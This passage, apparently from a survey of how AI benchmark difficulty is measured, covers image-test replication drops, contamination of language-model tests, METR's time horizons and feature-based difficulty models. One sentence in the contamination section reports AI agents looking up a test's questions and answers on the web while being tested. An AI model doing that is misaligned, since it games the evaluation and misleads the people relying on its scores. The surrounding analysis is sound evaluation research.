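| Every image at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest images in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

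Among the new sets, accuracy rises with selection frequency, as it should if the measure tracks difficulty. The original test set had the lowest average selection frequency, 0.71, so it should have been the hardest of the four, yet models did better on it than on two of the new sets. The study therefore couldn't explain the 11.8-point drop with its own measure of difficulty.

### How noise spoiled the match

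Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the problem to the small number of workers, about ten per image. Ten responses give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select an image, and matching on that estimate favours images whose rate was overestimated by chance.

Suppose every image in the old test has a true selection frequency of 0.8. Of 1,000 candidates for the new test, 200 also have a true frequency of 0.8 and the other 800 have 0.6, so the average is 0.64. Ten workers look at each image. To match the old images that got eight clicks, the researchers keep the candidates that also got eight.

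An image with a true frequency of 0.8 gets exactly eight clicks 30% of the time, so 60 of the clearer candidates pass. An image with a true frequency of 0.6 gets eight clicks only 12% of the time, but there are four times as many of these, so 97 pass. The 157 chosen images all scored 0.8, but their true average is 0.68. If ten new workers looked at them, their average score would fall to about 0.68, while the old images' average would stay at 0.8. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Things chosen for a high reading often got it partly by chance, and a second reading falls back towards the average of the group they came from.

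Suppose a classifier gets 90% of the clearer images right and 60% of the others. It scores 90% on the old images and 71% on the supposedly matched ones, even though its accuracy on each kind of image is the same in both tests. With 40 workers per image, the chosen candidates would have a true average of 0.78, and most of the gap would disappear.

Nobody can detect this bias from the readings used to select the images, because the old and new images appear to match perfectly on those readings. Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected fresh readings from 40 workers per image. The old images averaged 85.2% and the new images 80.7%. Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Both averages rose, perhaps because Engstrom and colleagues screened their workers, but the new images went from two points ahead to 4.5 points behind. The bias also appeared in the original data. When Engstrom and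 colleagues matched images on five workers' clicks and checked them against the other workers' clicks, the five workers' clicks overstated the true frequency by 2 to 3 points.

They then estimated how models would do on new images with the same selection frequencies as the old ones:

adjusted accuracy = sum over levels s of (accuracy on new images at level s) × (share of old images at level s)

Adjusting for selection frequency with the 40 new readings per image cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. But 40 readings still contain some noise. A standard correction called the jackknife, which estimates the remaining bias by leaving out one reading at a time, brought the drop to 4.6 points. Fitting curves to the true frequencies brought it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. By that last estimate, lower selection frequency accounts for about 8 of the 11.7 points. The rest could come from other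 differences between the images, from workers who are generally quick or slow to click, or from overfitting.

The correction also changed the slope. Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet now went with 1.01 (±0.09) points on the new one, so better models no longer clearly lost less accuracy. A slope of about 1 is still no evidence that later models had overfitted more.

This is good evidence that harder images caused most of the drop, with two reservations. First, workers may also reject an image because its label is wrong, and wrong labels lower accuracy without making the image hard to recognise, though Recht and colleagues removed mislabelled images from their new sets by hand. Second, selection frequency doesn't identify what makes an image hard. Recht and colleagues suggested small objects, photographic filters and unusual poses, but left these for later work.

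### Images that are harder only for networks

On CIFAR-10, the new images don't seem to be harder for people. Recht and colleagues compared human accuracy on the old and new images that were hardest for models, and found no significant difference. In an earlier paper, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), the same researchers looked through the new images that most models got wrong and could recognise all of them. They also added half of the new images to a network's training data, to see whether it only needed training on the new kind of picture. Accuracy on the other half rose from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another. But a thousand images is a small addition to a training set of 50,000, so the new images could still be of a different kind.

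A measure based on neural networks does differ between the old and new test images. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, trained several copies of a network from different random starting points and averaged the probabilities they gave to the ten categories. An image's "confusion score" is the entropy of this average, taken over the course of training. It is near zero if all the copies give almost all the probability to the same category, and about 2.3 if the average is equal for all ten. The mean score was 0.36 for the old images and 0.55 for the new ones.

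To predict a model's accuracy on new images without using their labels, Şimşek and colleagues sorted images into 40 bands by confusion score. They then averaged the model's accuracy on the old images across the bands, weighting each band by its share of the new images. Of the three newer test sets they tried, the prediction worked best on the one by Recht and colleagues and worst on one with many wrong labels, which the confusion score can't detect. The prediction could have failed, so its success supports the explanation that accuracy falls because the new images are harder. But the scores came from networks trained on CIFAR-10, so they measure difficulty for networks of that kind, and the researchers learned that scores from early in training predict best only after seeing the results.

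### Why the accuracies lie near a line

If we plot each model's accuracy on a new test set against its accuracy on the old one, the points lie close to a straight line. Recht and colleagues showed how a single scale of difficulty could produce this. Let Φ(z) be the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its centre. A model of skill s gets an image of difficulty τ right with chance Φ(s − τ), and the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model's accuracy is then

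accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to both sides turns accuracy into a score, (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), that is linear in skill. An accuracy of 50% gives a score of 0, and 84% gives about 1. Plotting each model's score on one test set against its score on another therefore gives points that lie exactly on a line. If the new set has a higher mean difficulty but the same spread, every model's score falls by the same amount.

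The published accuracies fit this simple case surprisingly well. Here are four of the CIFAR-10 models:

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Fall in accuracy | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet (the best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points | 0.45 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 points | 0.47 |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 points | 0.44 |
| Random features (the worst) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points | 0.45 |

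The best model seems to have lost far less accuracy than the worst, but only because it was close to 100%, where the same increase in difficulty lowers accuracy by fewer points. The slope of 1.7 is therefore not evidence that better models are less affected by the new images' difficulty. It is still evidence against overfitting, which should have made the newer models' scores fall further.

Recht and colleagues warned against taking their calculation as the true explanation of the line. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) derived an approximate line without assuming a difficulty for each image. Their argument requires that stronger models get right nearly everything that weaker ones do, a condition called dominance, and that the change between the test sets be moderate.

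Suppose a weak, a middle and a strong model get 60, 70 and 80 of 100 images right, and each gets right everything the weaker ones do. The middle model then gets ten images right that the weak one misses, and the strong model gets another ten that the middle one misses. If both groups of ten grow or shrink by the same factor on the new test, the three models lie exactly on a line when new accuracy is plotted against old. If each group can change by at most 20%, the worst case is that one becomes 12 images and the other 8, which puts the middle model 2 percentage points off the line between the other two. Images that all three models get right, or all three get wrong, can become more or less common without affecting this, because they move all the accuracies equally.

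Mania and Sra gave a counterexample for each condition on its own:

| | Weak | Middle | Strong | Middle model's distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 60% | 70% | 80% | |
| New test, perfect dominance, large change | 50% | 90% | 90% | 20 points |
| New test, independent models, moderate change | 64.6% | 57.3% | 82.6% | 16.3 points |

In the first counterexample, the images that separate the weak model from the middle one grow from 10% of the test to 40%, and those that separate the middle model from the strong one disappear. In the second, the test changes no more than ImageNet did between its two versions. Between those versions, each group of images that some but not all of three models got right shrank by at most 31% or grew by at most 38%, with an allowance of less than a point. Under perfect dominance, a change of that size could move the middle model at most 5.5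 points off the line.

Real classifiers come fairly close to dominance. For each pair among 66 ImageNet models, Mania and Sra measured how often the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong. This happened on less than 9% of images for every pair, and on less than 5% for about three-quarters of them. If this rate were capped at 5%, the middle model in the example could still be up to 8.4 points off the line. On the Φ⁻¹ scale, the real models were off by at most about one point of accuracy, so the argument explains why models fall roughly on a line but not why they fit it so closely.

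### Whether a line implies a single difficulty

Perfect dominance amounts to a single difficulty scale for these models, since we can rank each image by the weakest model that gets it right. But a single scale doesn't guarantee that the points fall near a line. In the first counterexample, the models keep perfect dominance on both tests, and the points are still far from a line.

A line doesn't guarantee a single difficulty scale either. If someone adds unreadable images to a test until they make up a tenth of it, every model's accuracy falls to 90% of its old value. All the points then lie exactly on a line, even if each model had been failing on different images.

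The 9% figure is also compatible with a second kind of difficulty. If two models have accuracies of 75% and 78%, and the weaker one is right and the stronger one wrong on 9% of all images, then the weaker model succeeds on 41% of the stronger model's failures. That is less than the 75% expected if their errors were independent, but still a substantial share. Şimşek and colleagues also cite work in which larger networks did worse than smaller ones on images from under-represented groups, which is the reverse of dominance.

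Mania and Sra knew of one exception to the trend on the new ImageNet test set. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from many sources, did better than its accuracy on the original test set predicted. They guessed that CLIP differed from earlier models in which images it got right, but left the analysis to others. If they were right, the new images were harder for the earlier models but less so for CLIP, which was trained differently.

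### Harder items or worse models

Some test builders make new tests harder by adding items that earlier models failed. Developers may then train new models on similar items, so both the test and the models change. *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) shows how to separate the two effects by measuring accuracy at each level of difficulty.

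They measured an image's difficulty by the average error of earlier models and built sets in which half of the images were a random sample and the other half came from the hardest available. They then trained networks on the original and on the harder sets. These are their results for CIFAR-10:

| Network | Trained and tested on original images | Trained and tested on harder set | Trained on harder set, tested on original images |
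|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 77.1% | 69.1% | 76.7% |
| Simple | 43.2% | 26.6% | 33.8% |

Both networks scored much lower on the harder set, but for different reasons. The convolutional network lost 8 points, nearly all because the test images were harder. The simple network lost almost 17 points, about 7 because the images were harder and about 9 because the network had become worse at ordinary images.

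An evaluator can estimate a network's accuracy on the original test from its results on the harder one. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues averaged each network's accuracy over five bands of difficulty in the harder set, weighting each band by its share of the original images, much as Engstrom and colleagues did with selection frequency. The estimates for the two networks were 76.4% and 33.6%, close to the measured 76.7% and 33.8%.

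The method works only if the new items within each band are like the old ones. When Mehrbakhsh and colleagues chose hard pictures of clothing so that every type of garment was equally common, the simple network's calculated accuracy was 78.8%, but its actual accuracy was 75.0%. The problem is likely to be worse when people write items to fool a model, because such items may differ from ordinary hard ones in ways that a difficulty band doesn't capture.

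### Questions the model has seen before

For language models, the main alternative to difficulty as an explanation is contamination, meaning that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Contamination raises scores on the old test, so a new test can look harder even if it isn't.

Contamination is common enough to take seriously. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched DCLM-baseline, a large collection of web text for training language models, and classed 27.7% of MMLU questions and 32.6% of ARC-Challenge questions as contaminated. Both are widely used multiple-choice tests. Developers often filter out training text that shares long runs of words with a test, but *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites research showing that rephrased questions can often get past such filters. It also describes a newer kind of contamination,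 in which an AI agent finds the questions and answers on the web during the test.

Finding a question in a training collection doesn't show that it changed any model's answer. The pattern of right and wrong answers isn't conclusive evidence either. *Lost in Benchmarks?* fitted an item response model to 11 tests and treated unusually high guessing rates as a warning sign of contamination, since even weak models can answer a question they have memorised. But it also found higher guessing rates on multiple-choice tests, where weak models can guess the answer.

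A better check is a new test that matches the old one in difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K without help from any language model. GSM1k matches GSM8K in the estimated number of steps per problem and in the size of the answers. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, hardly better than the 20% expected from guessing.

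Zhang and colleagues also compared how fast people could solve the problems. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, which suggests that the new problems are no harder. With so few people, though, the new problems could still take about 10% longer to solve. The researchers also tested two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, and found little difference in accuracy between the sets. This is probably weak evidence, because such early models solve few problems in either set.

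Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8 points lower. The drops were largest in certain families, such as Phi and Mistral, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. This difference between models is better evidence of contamination than the drop itself. Some models fell well below others that had matched them on GSM8K, whereas harder problems alone should have lowered their scores by similar amounts, as happened with the image classifiers. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions also tended to lose more (r² = 0.36), as we would expect if they had memorised some of the questions.

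The small drops of the leading models are harder to interpret, because those models already scored close to 100%. An increase in difficulty that takes one model from 70% to 62% would take another from 95% only to about 92%. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the view that strong models have learned to solve such problems whether or not they saw the test. Contaminated models could also do more than recite answers. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6 points, but it solved more than half of the new problems.

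*MathArena* (2025) used a stronger human comparison, the results of real contestants. It compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and adjusted for difficulty by comparing the human scores at the same rank in each year. If the score that put a contestant in the top 1% fell from one year to the next, a model's score should fall by a similar amount. Many models scored higher on the 2024 problems than this predicted, often by 10 to 20 points, and QwQ-Preview-32B did so by about 40. *MathArena* attributes the excess to contamination.

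That is plausible, but each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so 10 points is three problems. The comparison also assumes that problem sets equally hard for people are equally hard for models, and the Putnam ratings showed that this assumption can be badly wrong. If the 2024 problems happened to suit language models, every model would have done better on them than human scores predicted, even without having seen them. But that can't easily explain why QwQ-Preview-32B gained so much more than the others.

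A developer could avoid having to match difficulty by choosing half of a new test's questions at random, adding them to a model's training data, and comparing the model's accuracy on the two halves. The random choice makes the halves equally hard on average for any solver, so a difference larger than chance would have to come from the training. This would measure the effect of contamination for that model and that amount of exposure, but it couldn't show how much of an existing model's score came from questions in its training data.

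## Does the time a task takes people measure its difficulty for AI?

Human completion time has become the best-known measure of how hard a task is for AI, mostly because of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half of the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and it usually finishes them several times faster than the person would.

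### From human time to a horizon

METR's 2026 task suite contains 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take people from about a second to less than 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most task lengths come from paid professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, so successes after one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

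METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that METR fits to each model's results. With t for the length of the task, it simplifies to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. This is the two-parameter formula of item response theory, with log t as the item's difficulty and log h as the solver's ability, except that the slope belongs to the solver rather than the item. The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Each task's weight in the fit is one over the square root of the size of its family, so sixteen variants of one task count as much as four unrelated tasks.

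The same curve gives the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of roughly 1 hour 10 minutes. These imply a shallow curve, with a β of about 0.6. Doubling the length of a task from 12 to 24 hours would lower the model's chance of success only from 50% to 40%.

A few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve and raise a model's 50% horizon. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the curve became steeper and reached 50% sooner, so the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

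Estimates this close to the length of the suite's longest tasks are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public lowers the model's estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it did so well on a handful of research tasks among them. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

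On 20 November 2026, METR published an update that used a larger set of tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information in reporting that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and about every 131 days since 2023.

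### Why the measure isn't circular

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, so length doesn't depend on which AI models fail the task. The models' success rate could have been unrelated to length, and on some tasks it nearly is. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and that other researchers found the same across a broad range of paid work. The strong relation on software tasks therefore can't be assumed to hold for other tasks.

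However, a model's horizon is calculated from its own results, so saying it failed because the task is beyond its horizon is circular, unlike saying it failed because the task takes people 20 hours.

The human times also have weaknesses. METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it relied on an expert's estimate instead. Its analysis suggests that the times for 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks probably include a disproportionate number whose lengths were overestimated, for the same reason that images chosen for a high selection frequency later turned out to be less clear. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

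Errors of this kind matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves changed more, rising by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out. The analysis did not test whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the trend.

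### From model results back to human time

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, started from the models' results instead. They pooled results from METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, fitted a two-parameter item response model and obtained a difficulty b for every task. For the 170 METR tasks with known human times, they then fitted a straight line:

log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

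The line accounted for 81% of the variation in log time (R² = 0.81), and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. Liu and colleagues estimated the difficulties without using human times, so this was a real test of whether the two are related. The result is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the tasks range from seconds to many hours, and almost any sensible measure can tell a ten-second task from a ten-hour one.

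The harder test used the same line to predict human times on other benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified sorts 500 real software problems into four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. The predicted times rose from band to band and matched the bands better than estimates by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which had read the tasks. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, the predictions had an R² of 0.45 with the first human solvers' times, and 92.3% of them were within a factor of two. The tasks probably covered a fairly narrow range of times, since R² was only 0.45 even with so many predictions that close. Liu and colleagues had also left out every Cybench task that no model solved.

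For MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) and GDPval (work tasks from 44 occupations), Liu and colleagues predicted times but didn't compare them with measured human times. These extrapolations are accurate only if tasks that are equally difficult for models take people as long in a new field as in METR's suite, and the weak results for videos are a reason to doubt that. If legal work, say, takes people a long time for reasons that don't make it harder for a language model, the method will predict times that are too short, and no one will be able to detect the error from the models' results.

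Liu and colleagues also converted the best models' abilities into hours and found that the 50% horizon doubled about every six months. They describe this as independent confirmation of METR's trend. Their estimation method is independent, but they used METR's human times to set the scale and included METR's results in their data. The growth rate also depends on the line staying straight beyond the tasks that people have timed.

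### A stretch where time hardly matters

Nguyen and Fithian tested the straight-line assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They fitted one smooth curve for all the models, requiring only that difficulty never fall as human time rises. The curve was close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for the models than a three-minute one.

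As a result, equal steps on METR's chart don't always represent equal progress. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian calculated, the flexible curve also predicted results on task families left out of the fit better than a straight line did. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

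This is compatible with the R² of 0.81 that Liu and colleagues found, since a relation can be strong over a range from seconds to hours and still disappear over part of it. The flat stretch may come from how language models work or from which short tasks METR happened to include.

Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled their estimates of the models' abilities, without converting them to time, and compared them with METR's published horizons. The two sets were almost identical. METR's horizons matched these ability estimates more closely than they matched Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of the models' ability on this suite but a less reliable guide to the length of task they can do.

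### Tasks of equal length

Even if the trend between task length and difficulty is a perfectly straight line, two tasks that take people an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. A 2026 re-analysis on the forum LessWrong let each METR task's difficulty vary around the value predicted from its length. It estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

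When one-hour tasks vary in difficulty, "succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks" can refer to a task of typical difficulty or to one picked at random. Suppose there are three such tasks, and a model's chances of success on them are 99%, 80% and 20%. It succeeds 80% of the time on the task of typical difficulty, but only 66% of the time on a task picked at random, because the hard task lowers the average more than the easy one can raise it. At 50% the difference disappears, since chances of 90%, 50% and 10% average to 50%.

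In the re-analysis, the 80% horizons under the two definitions differed by about an order of magnitude. For a leading model of late 2025, the typical horizon was around 110 minutes and the random-task horizon was 5 or 6 minutes, while METR's published figure was 42 minutes. The re-analysis treated METR's figure as roughly a typical horizon and argued that the random-task horizon was the one that mattered in practice.

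In the comments, METR researchers agreed that the random-task definition was the right one, but said it was closer to what they already calculated. They fit their curve to all attempts at all tasks, so both easy and hard tasks that take people about an hour affect the curve's height at one hour. A wide spread of difficulty therefore makes the curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon without anyone having to estimate the spread. The re-analysis's author withdrew the statement that METR measured the typical horizon, but doubted that a simple curve could capture the average properly.

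If METR is right about its own method, 42 minutes and 5 minutes are two estimates of the same quantity, so the disagreement isn't about definitions. The spread in difficulty doesn't seem large enough to explain the 5-minute estimate. In the extreme case, a model always solves tasks below a certain difficulty and always fails those above it. To solve 80% of random tasks of some length, it must be able to solve one that is 0.84 standard deviations harder than average, which is as hard as an average task 4.7^0.84 = 3.7 times as long. The two horizons then differ by a factor of 3.7, and they differ by less if success declines more gradually. That would reduce 110 minutes to no less than about 30. The re-analysis also let discrimination vary from task to task, which may have lowered the average further.

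Another possible cause is error in the human times. A statistician who works with METR pointed out that the re-analysis had treated guessed and measured times alike, so bad guesses looked like differences in difficulty. If the errors are as large as METR estimates, they could account for nearly half of the variance behind the factor of 4.7 among tasks with guessed times, but less than a tenth among tasks that three people had completed. The statistician's own analysis treated the two kinds of task separately and gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

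### What else makes a task hard

If time doesn't capture everything that makes tasks hard, some other property should predict where models do better or worse than the time-based curve implies. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for such a property. GPT-5.4 examined each of METR's longer tasks from inside the working environment and scored it on about 25 features, nearly all yes or no. These included whether the agent could easily check its own score, whether the task resembled likely training tasks and whether it required new ideas. For each task, the analysis then took each model's actual success rate minus the rate predicted by that model's curve, and averaged the differences across four models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex).

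The features predicted almost nothing. The three that the author had named in advance as most promising all had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was in the opposite direction from the one expected. In a wider set, only one feature had a significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant, on just one of three measures. That feature was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew.

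This doesn't mean that human time is enough, because results still differed from the curve in ways the features didn't explain. Errors in the human times could hide a real effect of the features, since a task whose length is overestimated looks surprisingly easy whatever its features are. METR's suite is also a narrow selection of tasks that a computer can score. Within it, METR found that AI agents did worse on "messier" tasks, which have more of the complications of real work.

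In *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* (LessWrong, May 2026), a group called Fulcrum asks for a property of tasks that people can measure before AI can do them, that is easy to interpret, that has a steady trend, and that is "sufficient", meaning that it explains most of what makes a task hard. Human time does well on the first three criteria, though it is becoming harder to measure as tasks get longer. Fulcrum doubts that it is sufficient. If it were, well-specified and vague two-hour tasks would have the same success rate. Vague tasks are harder to write and score, so test suites contain too few of them. If models are worse at vague tasks, horizons overstate what models can do in ordinary work.

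The post recommends recording several properties of each task, including how long it takes people, how long it takes them with AI's help, and what someone would pay for a solution. No single property has to be sufficient. Price alone is a poor measure, for example, because what clients paid for the jobs in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming work, hardly correlated with difficulty.

Fulcrum prefers the combined cost of human and AI labour as its main measure. This would let people work as they normally do now, since many programmers are reluctant to do long tasks without AI. But it would also bring back some of the circularity that timing people avoids. If a task is cheap because AI does it well, its low cost can't explain the AI's success. Fulcrum notes that costs will fall as AI improves, and suggests keeping separate sets of tasks for different dates. Costs fixed at one date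 could then help explain the results of later models.

### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that models might fail more often on long tasks even if no part of those tasks is harder. If every minute of human working time carries the same small chance that an agent will make a mistake it can't recover from, the total risk grows with the length of the task, just as it does in tasks made of many small steps. METR excludes the clearest cases, such as a thousand separate one-hour maths problems, which it counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

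Let λ be the failure rate per minute and S(t) the chance that the agent is still on track after t minutes. In the next short interval dt, a share λ dt of the surviving attempts fail, so

dS/dt = −λS, which gives S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the half-life, the task length at which half of the attempts succeed, as in METR's curve. Solving 2^(−t/h) = 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, t = h × log₂(1.25) = 0.322h. With a half-life of 60 minutes, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes. The table compares this with METR's curve for the same 50% horizon and the slope of 0.6 found for Opus 4.6.

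| Length of task | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 80% |
| 19 minutes | 80% | 67% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 40% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 30% |

A constant failure rate has only one free parameter, so the 80% horizon must be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, that would put the 80% horizon at nearly four hours, over three times METR's estimate. Part of the gap may come from METR's method, since noisy human times and a few failures on easy tasks both make the fitted curve too shallow. But METR also fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall with task length and includes the constant rate as a special case. The Weibull curve predicted held-out results about as well as METR's usual curve. After a rough correction for noise, it gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 6 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon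 of 1 hour 14 minutes. Those horizons still imply that the failure rate falls as tasks get longer.

A falling failure rate could come from a spread of difficulties. Suppose half of the tasks of every length have a half-life of 20 minutes and half have one of 180 minutes. Success then averages 46% on one-hour tasks and 32% on two-hour tasks. With a single constant failure rate, it would have fallen to 21% on two-hour tasks. The agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but most of its successes come from the easier half, where that rate is lower. The shape of the curve therefore can't show whether agents become more reliable as they go on or tasks differ in difficulty.

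Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. If every task had the same failure rate per minute of task length, tasks of equal length would have the same chance of success. METR reports results for GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. A constant failure rate predicts that GPT-5 would succeed on 40% to 63% of attempts at these tasks, and that all six attempts would succeed or all six would fail on only 3% to 7% of the tasks. GPT-5 instead succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third.

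Across all 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian also found that a model's repeated attempts at a task usually had the same result. They all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% predicted by a curve that uses only task length and treats attempts as independent. So the tasks differ in something besides length. This may not be a difficulty that all models share, because another model could always solve a task that GPT-5 always fails. Even after giving every task its own difficulty, Nguyen and Fithian had to allow for some extra agreement between a model's attempts.

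Ord's mechanism, a constant failure rate, could still operate within each task, with a different rate for each. An evaluator could test this by starting agents from a correctly completed first half. If the failure rate is constant, an agent that completes a task half of the time should finish from the midpoint about 71% of the time, since 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. If the failures instead come from one hard step, nearly all of these attempts should succeed when that step is in the first half, and near 50% should succeed when it is in the second.

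## Can difficulty itself be explained?

An evaluator who says that a model failed because an item is hard can then ask what makes it hard. If the answer is a feature of the item, such as the number of steps needed to solve it, then "hard" only stood in for that feature.

### Difficulty as a sum of features

In 1973 Gerhard Fischer proposed the linear logistic test model. It keeps the Rasch formula, but calculates each item's difficulty from the item's features:

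bᵢ = c + w₁qᵢ₁ + w₂qᵢ₂ + … + w_K qᵢ_K

Here qᵢₖ is the amount of feature k in item i, the weight wₖ is how much each unit of that feature adds to difficulty, and c sets the zero point. The evaluator chooses the features in advance and estimates the weights from the solvers' answers.

Suppose some word problems differ in how many calculation steps they need and whether they require unit conversion. The fit gives c = −2, with a weight of 0.5 for each step and 1 for a conversion.

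| Steps | Conversion | Difficulty | Chance of success at ability 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | −0.5 | 62% |
| 3 | Yes | 0.5 | 38% |
| 5 | Yes | 1.5 | 18% |

The evaluator can fill in the last row even if no solver has tried a problem of that kind. The formula implies that all three-step problems without a conversion are equally hard and that a conversion adds one logit however many steps there are, so results could easily refute it. Real items rarely fit the formula exactly, so later versions add an error term for each item to represent the part of its difficulty that the features don't explain.

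In 1983 the psychologist Susan Embretson distinguished two ways of showing what a test measures. Construct representation identifies the processes and knowledge needed to answer the items, while nomothetic span shows what the scores correlate with. A vocabulary test may predict school grades well even if nobody knows how people arrive at their answers. Correlations between how hard questions are for models and how often people get them wrong, or how long people take, are closer to this second kind of evidence. Fischer's model can provide the first kind, but only if its features represent something the solver has to do. Word count, for example, could get a large weight without anyone knowing why long questions are harder.

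The main practical obstacle is that experts have to design the features and code every item by hand (Cui, Debelak and colleagues, 2026, *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*).

### Eighteen scales of demand

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Their method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), appeared in *Nature* in 2026. It uses 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven scales measure cognitive demands such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover things that make an item harder without demanding more skill or knowledge. Each level has a written description and three sample questions.

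Five people rated a sample of items and then settled on consensus ratings. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, scores averaged 0.83 among the five people and 0.86 between GPT-4o and their consensus.

In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) explain that the levels are based on how many people one would have to sample to be at least 95% sure of finding one who could answer. The number is ten at level 1, a hundred at level 2, and so on. The scales therefore don't depend on any model's results, but they reflect both a question's content and how many people could answer it. A rating of 4 for knowledge of chemistry is partly a judgment that few people know enough chemistry to answer.

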